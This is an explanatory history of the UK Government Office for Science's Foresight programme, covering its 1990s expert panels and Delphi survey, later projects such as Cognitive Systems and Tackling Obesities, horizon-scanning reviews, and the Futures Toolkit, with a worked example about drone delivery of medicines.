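# The UK Government Office for Science's Foresight programme and its work on future technologies

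## How the programme began: expert panels and a national survey, 1993 to 2002

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), led by the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, advises the British Prime Minister and Cabinet on science. Its Foresight programme studies how science and technology might change the country over the coming decades. An earlier body, the Office of Science and Technology (OST), launched the programme as Technology Foresight in September 1993, and the expert panels started work in 1994. Foresight reports advise ministers and are not statements of government policy.

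Foresight here means looking systematically at possible long-term futures in order to make better decisions now. Horizon scanning is narrower and involves searching for early signs of change that may matter later. A driver of change is a trend or force that shapes how a policy area develops, such as an ageing population. Critical uncertainties are factors that are both important to the outcome and very hard to predict. The number of 70-year-olds in fifteen years' time is fairly easy to estimate, for example, but the number who will still want paid work is much harder. A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future. POST's *Futures and Foresight* (2009), a briefing from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, describes scenarios as stories that help people accept that the future is uncertain and look for plans that would work in several possible futures. The programme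 made little use of scenarios in the 1990s and spent most of its effort asking experts which technologies mattered.

### Why the government wanted priorities

British officials knew about foresight long before they ran a national exercise, according to *Role and Effects of Foresight in the United Kingdom*, a paper by Luke Georghiou and Michael Keenan in a collection from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). In 1984 John Irvine and Ben Martin of Sussex University reviewed foreign exercises for the government's advisory council on applied research. The council produced a blueprint for a British exercise in 1986. In view of the political climate, it suggested that industry should run the exercise without the state, but industry did not take up the suggestion.

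After the general election of 1992, the government set up the Office of Science and Technology (OST) in the Cabinet Office to get more out of public spending on science. The OST had little direct control over that spending. Ministries kept about three-quarters of the government's research budget. The research councils, which fund university science, came under the OST but made most of their own spending decisions. A list of important technologies looked like a way for the OST to influence how these bodies spent their money.

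Japan had the longest record to learn from. Georghiou, who led the team supporting the British panels, noted in Times Higher Education's *Defining the tools for Foresight job* (1995) that Japan's Science and Technology Agency had run five large expert surveys since 1971. In a poll, most participating Japanese firms found the exercise useful for long-term planning. William Waldegrave, the Cabinet minister responsible for science, told the Commons in May 1993 that the Americans, Germans and Dutch also did foresight, and that "there may well be lessons to be learnt" (Hansard, 1993).

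Later that month, the UK Government published *Realising our potential* (1993), the first White Paper, or formal policy statement, on science in more than twenty years. Technology Foresight was its centrepiece. Much of the reasoning rested on the fact that British science made up only about 5% of the world's total. POST's *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a review of the programme for a newly elected Parliament, explains that this share made priorities and good international contacts essential. Sir William Stewart, who designed the programme as Chief Scientific Adviser, compared the 5% with Britain's 1% of the world's population in *One, two, three* (1996) and pointed to growing competition from the United States, Japan and the Pacific Rim.

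Choosing priorities was awkward for this government, however. John Major (1994), in *Mr Major’s Speech to the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee Lunch*, said that no country could compete in every area. As Prime Minister he also promised not to repeat the "picking winners" of the 1960s and 1970s, when officials had tried to choose the technologies that would succeed. The programme therefore had to set priorities without seeming to back particular technologies.

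### Fifteen panels and nine months

The programme began in September 1993 with a budget that Waldegrave put at about £1 million over two financial years in Hansard. The Chief Scientific Adviser chaired a steering group of industrialists, academics and officials that turned the White Paper's remit into a working plan. Workshops around the country tested the plan that autumn. Waldegrave reported in Hansard (1994) that the government had consulted well over 3,000 people by February 1994.

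The OST wanted to reach beyond the people who usually advised government, so it used co-nomination, in which experts name other experts and describe their own expertise. Nearly 1,400 people returned forms, which produced just under 6,000 names. Suggestions from research councils and departments brought the pool to about 10,000.

Waldegrave announced the 15 sector panels on 28 February 1994 (Hansard, 1994). They covered fields from chemicals, defence and energy to retail, financial services, and leisure and learning. Each had 15 to 20 or so unpaid members, mainly from industry. The OST had told them to expect about one day of work a month, but some chairmen worked every weekend because ministers wanted results within about nine months, in time for the government's science spending plans of May 1995.

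Every panel identified market and social trends for the next 10 to 20 years, sketched scenarios for its sector, and compared Britain with other countries. The panels consulted outside experts through regional workshops and a compulsory survey. They were then supposed to score possible priorities for attractiveness and feasibility. A field was attractive if it met economic and social needs and offered scientific opportunities. It was feasible if Britain had the scientific strength and the industry to exploit it at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable time. Georghiou and Keenan found that most panels applied these criteria only nominally. Some used a simpler analysis of strengths and weaknesses, and others said that their priorities were obvious.

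The panels published their reports in 1995, with more than 360 recommendations on research, skills, regulation and other matters. OST officials asked the steering group to pick a short list of "super-priorities". Its members refused, saying they did not know enough to choose between, for example, a chemicals project and a transport one. Instead, they voted on broad themes that cut across the sectors. Times Higher Education saw a preliminary voting paper, dated March 1995, that listed more than 20 technologies. The final report named 27 priorities, among them catalysis, materials and communicating with machines.

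Critics disagreed about what was wrong with this list. Georghiou and Keenan thought it was so broad that it covered much of what British researchers were already doing, and that it sorted themes into three groups without really ranking them. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, objected in *Technology Foresight* (1995) that the steering group had ranked its themes even though every panel had declined to rank its own. It warned funders not to treat the ranking as definitive. On either view, the list was not a good tool for moving money from one field to another.

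### The Delphi survey

The compulsory survey was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in repeated rounds. After each round they see how the others answered and may revise their own views. The answers are anonymous, so in principle nobody defers to a well-known expert.

A panel drafted statements such as "word accuracy of continuous handwriting recognition systems is better than 99%", which POST reprinted, and sent them to experts it had chosen. Each respondent rated their own knowledge of the topic as "unfamiliar", "casually acquainted", "familiar", "knowledgeable" or "expert", then judged the statement for feasibility, likelihood and so on. The organisers sent back the combined answers, and respondents could revise their own.

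The figures below are invented. They show how 60 people with some knowledge of the subject might have answered if asked when the statement would come true.

| Expected date (illustrative) | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| By 2000 | 12 | 8 |
| 2001 to 2005 | 20 | 29 |
| 2006 to 2010 | 16 | 17 |
| After 2010, or never | 12 | 6 |

In this example, the number expecting success between 2001 and 2010 rises from 36 to 46. A panel could use that period as a rough date when deciding whether research on handwriting recognition deserved support. It could not tell from the table whether the ten who changed their answers had thought harder or disliked being outliers. The published results for each statement in the real survey had one line for all respondents and another for those who rated themselves at least "familiar" with the topic.

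Many participants hated the exercise. The Royal Society called the survey "largely worthless to date" and said it had taken far more time and money than its value to the panels justified, but that the regional workshops had been well worth holding. Georghiou, whose team ran the survey, had already defended the method in Times Higher Education. He wrote that the panels had received 2,585 completed forms by the deadline, with an average of 57 answers per topic from the more expert respondents, so each question reached more specialists than any panel had among its members. He called the usual alternative a "Bunch Of Guys Sat Around A Table".

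Georghiou's later work with Keenan gives better evidence because it compares how two panels used the Delphi survey. The Health and Life Sciences panel preferred its own questionnaire, wrote its Delphi statements in a single afternoon, and admitted that they were poor. The results had little influence on its report. The Financial Services panel spent four or five meetings on its statements, wrote at least three drafts, and used the results extensively. Even so, the members whom Georghiou and Keenan interviewed found the process cumbersome and would have liked a simpler survey next time.

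The survey's biggest problem was its timetable. The second round distinguishes a Delphi from an ordinary questionnaire, but its results came too late to help the panels, which had already identified their priorities. The OST then played the survey down and did not put searchable results online until 1998, when they initially drew around 4,000 hits a week. GO-Science has since used the method again on a smaller scale. In the UK Government's *Drivers of technological needs project*, the experts could know who else was taking part but not what the others had said.

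### What POST found in 1997

POST estimated that the programme had cost over £6 million in OST staff time and consultancy, and that the time given by panel members, workshop participants and survey respondents was probably worth more. In October 1995, the Royal Society had put OST spending at £1.6 million.

POST reported wide agreement that the programme had strengthened networks by lowering barriers between academics and industrialists, between disciplines and between companies, and the Royal Society said the same. Stewart cited a project on risk in which financial institutions worked with the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. This evidence comes largely from participants, though. Georghiou and Keenan knew of no comprehensive evaluation and described their own, done on "a shoestring budget", as the most extensive to date.

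The programme's main new fund was the Foresight Challenge, which offered £40 million over three years for joint research by universities and industry on Foresight priorities. It received more than 500 applications in its first round and funded 24. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) saw this gap as a sign that the programme was not reaching its full potential. That is plausible, but the number of applications was also partly due to the priorities, which were so many and so broad that applicants could claim a wide range of projects fitted them. According to Georghiou and Keenan, the 24 winners brought in £64 million of private money on top of £30 million from the government.

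The OST claimed a large influence on the research councils, and an official estimate in 1997 classed 54% of their spending as in line with Foresight priorities. POST answered that most of this would probably have happened anyway and that the real effect was at the margins. Georghiou and Keenan report a widespread belief that the councils had relabelled existing projects to look cooperative. They also argue that the councils, which the White Paper had reorganised to listen more to industry, found the results useful in their own right. The 54% figure measures only the overlap between spending and priorities, so it does not show how much Foresight changed the spending.

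Other departments responded less. The Whitehall Foresight Group, a committee of civil servants meant to coordinate them, had little impact and lapsed after about a year, though the Labour government later revived it. In July 2000, a speaker at a discussion summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000) still wondered how much the first round had affected government spending decisions.

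The panels left nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, off their priority lists. POST found that this appeared to be a "fatal handicap" when the field competed for support. But omission was a poor measure of a field's importance. Panel members called the selection somewhat subjective, and the Health and Life Sciences panel had deliberately omitted important fields that it assumed would get money anyway. POST warned that a fund accepting only topics on the original lists would freeze the research agenda as people had seen it in 1994 or earlier.

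By contrast, Michael Rader (2003) reports in *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* that the first-round materials panel was said to be a major force behind British acceptance of nanotechnology and had encouraged support for two research centres. Both accounts may be right. The panels kept working after their 1995 reports, so the materials panel could have promoted nanotechnology even though the published lists had missed it.

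### The second round and its early end

The government began consulting on a new round in 1997. By then it had dropped "Technology" from the programme's name, partly to interest company directors outside research departments. Physics World's *New look for Foresight* (1998) reported plans to add themes such as ageing, crime and sustainable development, which answered a common complaint that the first round had focused on technical fixes and neglected social change.

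The round started on 1 April 1999 with ten sector panels and three thematic ones, on the ageing population, crime prevention and manufacturing. The Home Office paid for the crime panel and expected to use the panel's findings in its own strategy. The round did not include a Delphi survey. The panels shared a "knowledge pool", an online and paper library of earlier studies, and set up more than 50 task forces on specific questions. Outside bodies such as the Institute of Physics ran over 30 associate programmes under the Foresight name, because the OST lacked the resources to support more panels.

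The second round produced 103 papers and reports and 160 workshops and seminars. Rader cites Ian Miles, a historian of the programme, who judged that it had far less impact than the first. Rader attributes this to a range of work that was too broad for the smaller panels to coordinate. Participants had praised the knowledge pool, but apparently few people used it, and ministers criticised individual reports in Parliament. The steering group made no recommendations of its own and issued only a 15-page brochure of main messages. Miles (2005) adds in *UK Foresight* that the second round had weaker links to innovation policy.

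The OST stopped the round early, in 2002, a decision Rader attributes mainly to a change of Chief Scientific Adviser. The new adviser, David King, compared the old and new programmes in slides published by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2003). The two panel rounds had produced 92 reports and occupied up to 40 officials, plus 500 people on panels and task forces. From 2002 a staff of 25 would run no more than four projects at a time, each on a single subject, and bring in outside experts as needed.

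## Focused projects and horizon scanning, 2002 to 2015

David King's new projects had no fixed procedure at first, but within a few years they followed a common pattern. Each concerned several departments and looked up to 80 years ahead. Foresight paid leading academics to review the relevant science and usually brought in consultants to write scenarios. Ministers and senior officials sponsored the work, because Foresight needed departments to take up its findings. About a year after publication, Foresight brought the main stakeholders together again to see what the project had led to. By the time of the Government Office for Science's *Tackling Obesities* mid-term review in 2010, the standard method also included a systems map, a diagram of how the causes of a problem affect one another.

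### Cognitive Systems

The first project, Cognitive Systems, began in April 2002 to explore whether people who study brains and people who build computers could learn from each other. It published its findings in November 2003. The participants defined a cognitive system as a natural or artificial system, such as a brain or a robot, that processes information, for example to perceive, learn, reason or act. The two groups had mostly worked apart for a decade or more. Foresight's overview of the project, *Where brains meet technology*, partly attributes this to earlier disappointments in AI, which had relied on oversimplified ideas of how the brain works.

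Sir John Taylor, head of the research councils, directed the project. The neuroscientist Richard Morris and the engineer Lionel Tarassenko led its scientific work. Workshop participants chose the topics, and leading researchers then wrote 11 reviews, seven from the life sciences and four from the physical sciences. Each review set out the current limits of a field, its likely advances and its open questions. Some subjects came up in both areas, so there was one review on human speech and another on automatic speech recognition. A science writer put the reviews into language that both life scientists and physical scientists could follow.

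Two further workshops used the reviews to look for joint research. Foresight then commissioned four "Grand Challenges", proposals too ambitious for one team with one grant. They dealt with human memory and digital records, how animals and machines work out where they are, rhythmic activity in the brain, and speech. A conference in September 2003 backed three and rejected one. According to Foresight's review one year on (2004), the project cost £355,000 against a budget of £250,000, and its events involved 352 experts and other interested people.

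One aim of the project was to look 10 to 20 years ahead, to between 2013 and 2023. Foresight expected that computers would not get from recognising speech to natural conversation "simply by throwing computer power at the problem", and hoped that a better understanding of the brain would help. By 2023, the chatbot ChatGPT could converse fluently on almost any subject. OpenAI had trained a very large neural network on huge amounts of text, using far more computing power than any researcher had in 2003. It also needed a new network design and people to rate the answers, so Foresight was right that computing power alone would not be enough. Although neural networks were originally inspired by the brain, neuroscience of the kind the project reviewed contributed little to these systems, and computing power mattered much more than the participants had expected.

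The project was more accurate about how the technology would be used. A short UK Government brief, based on a review by the Bristol technologist Bill Sharpe, described "agents", or programs that act on their own and deal with one another. It raised the question of how to regulate software "booking holidays for us, participating in on-line auctions" or steering a car. In 2023, agents built on language models were mostly experiments that often failed partway through a task. Today they can work for hours, alone or in teams, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Sharpe's description was broadly right, although agents became dependable enough for such work only after the 20 years the project covered.

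Sharpe also thought it could "only be a matter of time before we start to prefer automated control" of cars. By 2023 the American company Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco. It has since expanded to other cities, but people still drive most cars themselves. Sharpe gave no date, so this expectation is hard to assess. The brief warned against relying on predictions and focused more on the questions the technology would raise. One was what would happen when millions of semi-autonomous devices interacted, even if each was predictable on its own. Automated share trading had already set off cascades of unintended transactions, and Foresight returned to that subject with a project on computer trading that reported in 2012.

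Four research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, responded quickly by inviting joint proposals from the two fields, and had received 15 by December 2004. More than 150 scientists attended workshops to develop proposals, with no promise of funding. Foresight also commissioned independent research into whether the project had created lasting networks. Only 30 of the 110 people approached replied, but the researchers identified three new networks. Foresight admitted that it had not planned or set aside money for follow-up, but it did both for later projects.

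### Two axes and four futures

Cognitive Systems was mainly about the direction of research. Tackling Obesities, which reported in October 2007, had to help departments choose policies for the next 40 years, and scenarios were central to it. Chipperfield, O'Brien and colleagues describe in *Tackling Obesities* how the consultancy Outsights built the scenarios with a wide range of participants over six months in 2006. Participants identified 29 drivers of change in three workshops and several smaller meetings, then agreed on two core uncertainties and turned each into an axis between two plausible extremes.

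They called one axis "Values". At one end people put themselves first, and at the other they put the community and wider society first. The other axis, "Nature of Response", covered how society deals with long-term problems such as climate change, ageing and obesity. It ran from "anticipate and prepare" to "react and mitigate". Crossing the axes gives four futures:

| | Anticipate and prepare | React and mitigate |
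|---|---|---|
| **People put themselves first** | Consumers push companies to plan for the long term | Individuals and companies deal with problems as they arise |
| **People put society first** | Society plans together for the long term | Society shares the burden but acts late |

The consultants wrote a history of each future from 2010 to 2050, along with present-day signs that it might be on the way. They left the level of obesity open, and participants read each finished story and scored its effect on obesity in the whole population, obesity in children, and the gap between rich and poor. A score of zero meant no change from the current trend.

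In the future at the top left of the table, shoppers reject companies they think harm people's health, and food companies compete to sell healthier products. The participants still expected obesity in the whole population to rise faster than the current trend, and scored it +1. Weak government has left towns and transport much as they were, so people are no more active, and being slightly overweight has come to seem normal. Childhood obesity scored −1.5 because parents and companies take a longer view of children's health. The gap between rich and poor scored 0. The scores are the participants' judgements, not the results of a statistical model.

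Experts then picked 17 areas where government might intervene and used the scenarios to consider how well each intervention would work in all four futures, a method now called policy stress-testing. A policy that works in every future is safer, for example, than one that works only when people put society first. A separate computer model projected from existing trends that 60% of men and 50% of women could be obese by 2050. Ministers therefore had a forecast of what might happen if nothing changed, and a way to compare responses if society did change.

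The method is easy to explain, and four stories are few enough to remember. However, the choice of axes determines the main differences between the stories. A new drug that made weight loss easy could appear in any of the four, but no two would differ mainly over whether it existed. GO-Science's later AI scenarios used more than two axes.

### What the LSE evaluation found

In early 2008 Foresight asked the Public Policy Group at the London School of Economics (LSE) what eight of its projects had achieved. Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008), in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, held about 50 interviews with researchers and users, ran web surveys, and searched for mentions of the projects in the press and on government, academic and other websites. They ranked the projects as follows:

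| Project | Findings published | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Future Flooding | April 2004 | Major in most sectors |
| Tackling Obesities | October 2007 | Major in most sectors |
| Infectious Diseases | April 2006 | Major but uneven |
| Brain Science, Addiction and Drugs | July 2005 | Major but uneven |
| Cognitive Systems | November 2003 | Moderate in some sectors |
| Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention | June 2004 | Moderate in some sectors |
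| Intelligent Infrastructure | January 2006 | Moderate in some sectors |
| Electromagnetic Spectrum | April 2004 | Low or uncertain |

Future Flooding combined a national computer model of flood risk with the judgement of about 45 senior scientists. They expected the risk to grow by 1.5 to 20 times, depending on the scenario, if flood management did not change. The project accounted for about a third of the mentions that the LSE team found on government websites. It was the only project for which the team found "unmistakeable evidence" that it had played a significant part in changing Treasury budgets. Annual funding for flood risk was due to rise from £500 million to £800 million, but civil servants told the team that the project had only "partially influenced" this decision.

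*From flood science to flood policy* (Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues, 2013) reached a similar view several years later. It concluded that Future Flooding gave legitimacy to the change in flood policy and added momentum to ideas officials already had, but did not create the change. Evans had been the first author of the original flooding report, so the assessment was not fully independent, although two Oxford researchers who had played no part in the project gathered the evidence.

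Tackling Obesities contributed to *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*, a £372 million government strategy published three months later. Infectious Diseases brought together government experts on plant, animal and human disease, who then won £1.5 million to develop a handheld device for identifying diseases in the field. One scientist said they would not have thought of the device without meeting colleagues from the other disciplines.

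Dunleavy and his LSE colleagues struggled to find any specific, major effect of Cognitive Systems on government. A fairly wide range of public bodies mentioned the project, but not often. "The corridors of power are far away," one of the project's researchers told the team. Its influence on research was easier to trace. Memories for Life, a network that grew out of one of the Grand Challenges, received about £60,000 from the engineering research council. The evidence for other projects' influence was sometimes even weaker. One researcher said that the Department for Transport had used the Intelligent Infrastructure scenarios in its business planning, but the team could find nobody at the department to confirm it.

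The team's main explanation for the differences was timing. The two most influential projects finished before a major government strategy, when officials were looking for evidence. The team also stressed tight research questions. Some project teams had commissioned 15 or more pieces of research before deciding what they wanted to know, and then could not combine the results. In better projects, each reviewer had a specific question to answer, which made it possible to write a single coherent report. The team also found that some modellers never met the scientists who were supposed to use their work. One consultant said that "reading other people's scenarios is notoriously boring", which is a good reason to involve the intended users in writing them.

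The timing explanation is plausible, but eight projects are too few to test it. Ministers were already worried about flooding and obesity, which could explain both the coming strategies and the interest in Foresight's reports. Tackling Obesities also had influence through its lead researchers, some of whom chaired or guided the panels that oversaw the government's strategy. The LSE team finished only seven months after that report came out, so they could not tell how long its influence would last.

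The evidence had other weaknesses. Many interviewees had worked on the projects, and most survey respondents were academics in science, technology, engineering or medicine. A mention on a website shows that someone noticed a report, but not whether the report changed a decision. Foresight also commissioned the evaluation, although the team still criticised its website for holding an "unfathomable array of outputs" in which they had trouble finding the main reports.

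### The Horizon Scanning Centre and robot rights

Alongside these projects, the Horizon Scanning Centre covered a much wider range of subjects. In December 2006 it published a collection of short papers, called scans, that looked as far ahead as 2056. The centre then belonged to the Office of Science and Innovation, which had replaced the OST and became GO-Science the following year. Outsights produced the papers with the polling company Ipsos MORI. Richard O'Brien, who also worked on the obesity scenarios, explained the method to The Register (2006). His team started with authoritative evidence on existing trends, then added material from journals, interviews with "leading thinkers" and blogs.

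*Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?*, a paper of just over 700 words, became far better known than the rest. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who read it after seeing the press coverage, summarised its argument in *The Rights of Robot* (2007). If robots gained artificial intelligence, people might call for them to have human rights. According to a news agency story, *Study citizen robots will want rights* (2006), the paper did not assess how likely such robots were, and the issue was not expected to arise for at least 20 years. If robots did win rights, governments might have to provide them with income support, housing and "robo-healthcare".

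Some journalists presented this conditional claim as a prediction. Network Computing's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* (2006) reported that robots would have the same rights as humans in about 50 years and would be expected to vote and pay taxes. The press deserves much of the blame, but a paper that describes a startling future without stating how likely it is will be easy to misread.

*Autonomous Robots and the Law*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, makes the more serious criticism that the government's paper dwelt on rights and pensions for robots when the pressing legal questions were who should pay for the harm they cause and who should answer for their crimes. Foresight already had a more practical starting point in its own files, because Sharpe had raised questions of responsibility and accountability for automated cars in 2003. The 20 years have now passed,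 and people do argue about whether AI systems could have rights or moral status, though mostly about chatbots and other software rather than robots.

The centre's later work was more closely linked to spending decisions. In written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, the government said that its 2012 report *Technology and Innovation Futures* had informed negotiations over the science budget and the business department's choice of "Eight Great Technologies". The government was describing its own work, and did not say what would have been different without the report.

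### The Day review and the 2014 committee report

By 2012 many departments had horizon scanning teams of their own. The Cabinet Secretary, Sir Jeremy Heywood, asked Jon Day, chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, to review how well the whole system worked. Chambers (2013) reported in *New structure to help plan for long term* that Day submitted his review at the end of 2012 and that the government declassified it in January 2013 and accepted all its recommendations. Day thought that inconsistent use of the term "horizon scanning" had helped keep the work out of government decisions. He defined it as a systematic search for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the current Parliament. The Government Office for Science still used his definition in *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025).

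The government launched a new horizon scanning programme in the Cabinet Office in July 2013. Its first task was to get departments to work together. Groups of officials from different departments, called communities of interest, studied subjects such as emerging technologies and reported to an advisory group under Heywood.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised the government's horizon scanning programme in a report in May 2014. UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014), which announced the report, quoted the committee's chair, Andrew Miller, calling the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views". He said that the new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants and that the programme did not even have its own web page. The committee also thought the government was neglecting the Foresight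 team, which it considered excellent. It blamed Foresight's limited effect on policy on GO-Science's place in the business department, and recommended moving it to the Cabinet Office.

That diagnosis does not fit easily with the LSE findings. Future Flooding and Tackling Obesities had both influenced national strategies even though Foresight was outside the Cabinet Office. A more central position might have helped the weaker projects, but Foresight's location cannot explain why these two did so much better than the others.

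The government's reply appears in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014). Ministers refused to move GO-Science, arguing that it benefited from being near the officials responsible for science, universities and innovation, and that the Chief Scientific Adviser, Sir Mark Walport, already reported directly to Heywood. They also declined to rename the work "futures research", as the committee had suggested, because they had spent a year promoting the existing name.

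In response to the "echo chamber" charge, ministers listed the outsiders they had consulted. More than 200 people from government, industry and universities had attended a symposium in February 2014, and the group on emerging technologies included the Royal Society, the engineering firm Arup and BP. This answered part of the criticism, but officials still controlled the programme that the outsiders advised. Ministers also promised a web page and regular publications, and pointed to the merger of the Horizon Scanning Centre with the Cabinet Office's own team. The Cabinet Office's *Introduction to the Horizon Scanning Programme team* (2014) confirms that the merger took place in March 2014, two months before the committee reported.

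The first papers came out that December. According to the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014) announcement, they covered natural resources, emerging economies, emerging technologies and the social attitudes of young people. MPs later complained again that the programme published too slowly and had no outside members on its oversight group, as Civil Service World's *Science cuts could undermine evidence-based policy, MPs warn* reported. This time they also wanted the programme's team to merge with Foresight, so that the government would have a single source of horizon scanning.

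## The Futures Toolkit, the Trend Deck and technology assessments, 2016 to 2026

According to the Cabinet Office, every Whitehall department did some form of horizon scanning by 2016. A joint Cabinet Office and GO-Science team supported them. Foresight's own projects could cover only a few subjects at a time, so GO-Science put more effort into helping other departments study the future themselves, through guides, training, a network and a list of approved consultants. Foresight's projects continued, and have included one on the resilience of British supply chains.

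### The present team

GO-Science's Technology Insights, Futures and Foresight team is now responsible for the work. It promotes "futures thinking", GO-Science's general term for foresight and related work. In *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, updated in October 2025, GO-Science says it wants all civil servants to routinely consider future change when they give advice, make decisions or propose investments. The team offers civil servants a monthly introduction, a one-hour online course, quarterly training in its methods and a three-week online masterclass. It also runs the Government Futures Network, where officials from different departments share their work.

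Public bodies can hire one of 35 outside suppliers through the Futures Procurement Framework without running a full competition of their own. In *New Futures Procurement Framework* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced plans for a £9 million replacement.

MPs had wanted a single source of horizon scanning, but several teams still do it. A Foresight team in the Cabinet Office's Joint Data and Analysis Centre works with GO-Science, and many departments have their own teams. Defra, the environment department, used scanners who covered every region of the world. *Weak signals and trend analysis horizon scanning* describes how they collected weak signals, or faint early signs of change, every day and wrote up the six most novel each fortnight.

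### Twelve tools

The government's horizon scanning programme released a trial version of a toolkit in 2014. The Cabinet Office said that more than 200 practitioners had contributed and 70 strategists had tested an earlier draft. GO-Science's first full edition is dated November 2017. Alister Wilson (2018), in *Making sense of the future*, described its 12 tools, which he had helped to develop as a consultant. GO-Science produced the current version, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), with another consultancy, SAMI Consulting. It also has 12 tools, grouped under three questions:

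| Question | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| What is changing? | Delphi | Collects expert opinion in anonymous rounds |
| | Seven Questions | Uses a set interview to draw out hopes, fears and priorities |
| | Horizon scanning | Searches for early signs of change |
| | Three Horizons | Links today's arrangements to emerging ones |
| | Driver mapping | Sorts drivers by importance and certainty |
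| So what for our futures? | SWOT | Lists strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats |
| | Scenarios | Describes several plausible futures |
| | Visioning | Describes a future that people want |
| | Futures Wheels | Traces the effects of one change |
| Now what do we do? | Policy stress-testing | Tries out a policy in each scenario |
| | Roadmapping | Sets out the stages towards a goal |
| | Backcasting | Works back from a preferred future to the present |

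GO-Science suggests seven combinations, which it calls pathways. The quickest takes a day and uses ready-made scenarios. The most thorough combines nine tools and can take several months.

In the 1994 Delphi survey, the panels sent thousands of experts statements to judge. GO-Science now recommends running a Delphi with 12 to 16 experts, who first name the issues themselves, then choose the most important and finally rank them. This avoids badly drafted statements, but with so few experts the results depend more on who chooses them.

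### A worked example

Suppose a department is considering whether to support drone deliveries of medicines in rural areas. The example is invented, but the steps come from the 2024 Toolkit. The team first agrees on a scoping question, which defines the subject and how far ahead to look. A question about drones alone would miss other changes in how people get medicines, so the team asks, "How might people in rural areas get their medicines in 2040?"

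For the horizon scan, the team recruits up to ten people with different backgrounds. They search outside their usual sources, for example in foreign newspapers, specialist journals and other organisations' scans. Each writes about one page a week on a sign of change and why it might matter. One might report on a drone trial on a Scottish island, and another on villages losing their pharmacies. The team records the source, date and subject of every scan, partly to check that it is not collecting only technology news. At a workshop, the scanners judge the likelihood and impact of each development and choose four to eight drivers for their report. GO-Science advises them to include some unlikely developments that would have a large impact.

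Driver mapping then sorts the drivers by how much they matter to the policy and how certain their outcomes are:

| Driver (illustrative) | Importance | Outcome | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rural population gets older | High | Fairly certain | Act now |
| Drones learn to cope with bad weather | High | Uncertain | Use in scenarios |
| Village pharmacies close | High | Uncertain | Use in scenarios |
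| Drones become quieter | Low | Uncertain | Keep watching |
| Medicine packaging becomes lighter | Low | Fairly certain | Set aside |

The ratings are the participants' own judgements, so a driver they underestimate drops out at this stage, much as nanotechnology dropped off the priority lists of the 1990s.

The team turns the critical uncertainties into axes of uncertainty, like those in the obesity project. For example, one axis might run from drones flying in almost any weather by 2040 to storms still grounding them for days. The other might run from most villages keeping a pharmacy to nearly all losing theirs. The two axes should be independent, so that all four combinations make sense and differ clearly. GO-Science suggests pairing a technological change with a social one. Participants then describe life in each of the four futures and give each a name that does not reveal which they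 prefer.

Policy stress-testing takes about two hours. Each group takes one scenario, imagines living in it and rates every policy as robust, redundant or in need of modification. Participants may not change the scenario to make a favourite policy work. The results for two policies might look like this:

| Scenario for 2040 (illustrative) | Drone landing sites in every village | Lockers that vans or drones can fill |
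|---|---|---|
| Drones fly in most weather, pharmacies stay | Modify: urgent orders only | Modify: for use when the pharmacy is shut |
| Drones fly in most weather, pharmacies close | Robust | Robust |
| Storms ground drones, pharmacies stay | Redundant | Modify: for use when the pharmacy is shut |
| Storms ground drones, pharmacies close | Modify: add vans for bad weather | Robust |

The lockers are useful in all four futures, so the department could start installing some now. It might keep the landing sites as a contingency plan until it knows more about how drones cope with storms. GO-Science calls a single workshop "a rough and ready process" and says complex policies may need several.

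Backcasting starts from a future that the department wants, in this case one in which every rural patient in 2040 can get urgent medicine within three hours. Participants then work back to the present, asking at each step what must happen first. Every village might need a locker by 2037. The aviation regulator would have to approve routine drone flights by about 2033, which would require safety evidence from a trial in 2030. The department would therefore have to choose a trial area soon.

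Participants also mark each event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control. The department can buy lockers but cannot approve flights, so its action plan should set out who makes that decision and how the department could influence it. In a 90-minute version, one group plans forward from today while another works back from the goal, and the groups then compare their timelines.

### What the 2024 version added

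GO-Science's announcement, *The new Futures Toolkit is here!*, lists two new tools, Futures Wheels and Three Horizons, and two new ways to build scenarios. A Futures Wheel has one change at its centre and the effects in rings around it. If the change is the closure of a village pharmacy, for example, the first ring might show that patients have to travel further, the second that some stop collecting their prescriptions, and the third that more of them end up in hospital.

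Three Horizons is a method for charting how today's arrangements fade while new ones emerge. Participants discuss the present, then the distant future, and finally work out the transition between them. The method first appeared in a management book in 1999. Bill Sharpe and Anthony Hodgson later adapted it during a Foresight project.

The first new way to build scenarios uses four standard plots, or archetypes, from the futures researcher Jim Dator: continued growth, collapse, a disciplined society that adapts to limits, and transformation. A team doesn't have to choose axes, but the scenarios may be less closely tied to its policy question.

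The second method, morphological analysis, can handle more than two uncertainties. Its users list the combinations of outcomes and remove those that make no sense. With two possible outcomes for each uncertainty, three uncertainties give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and five give 32. The medicines team could add a third uncertainty, whether most rural patients collect their medicines from a village pharmacy or have them delivered. If nearly all village pharmacies have closed, most patients cannot collect from one, which rules out two of the eight combinations, one for each outcome of the drone axis. The team would then develop the most interesting of the remaining six. GO-Science also used this method for its AI scenarios.

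### How officials have used the Toolkit

Most of the evidence comes from GO-Science itself. GO-Science's *Future proof policy* (2021) describes how an intern asked officials across government which futures tools they used in making policy. Their answers went into a guide to using the tools at different stages of policymaking.

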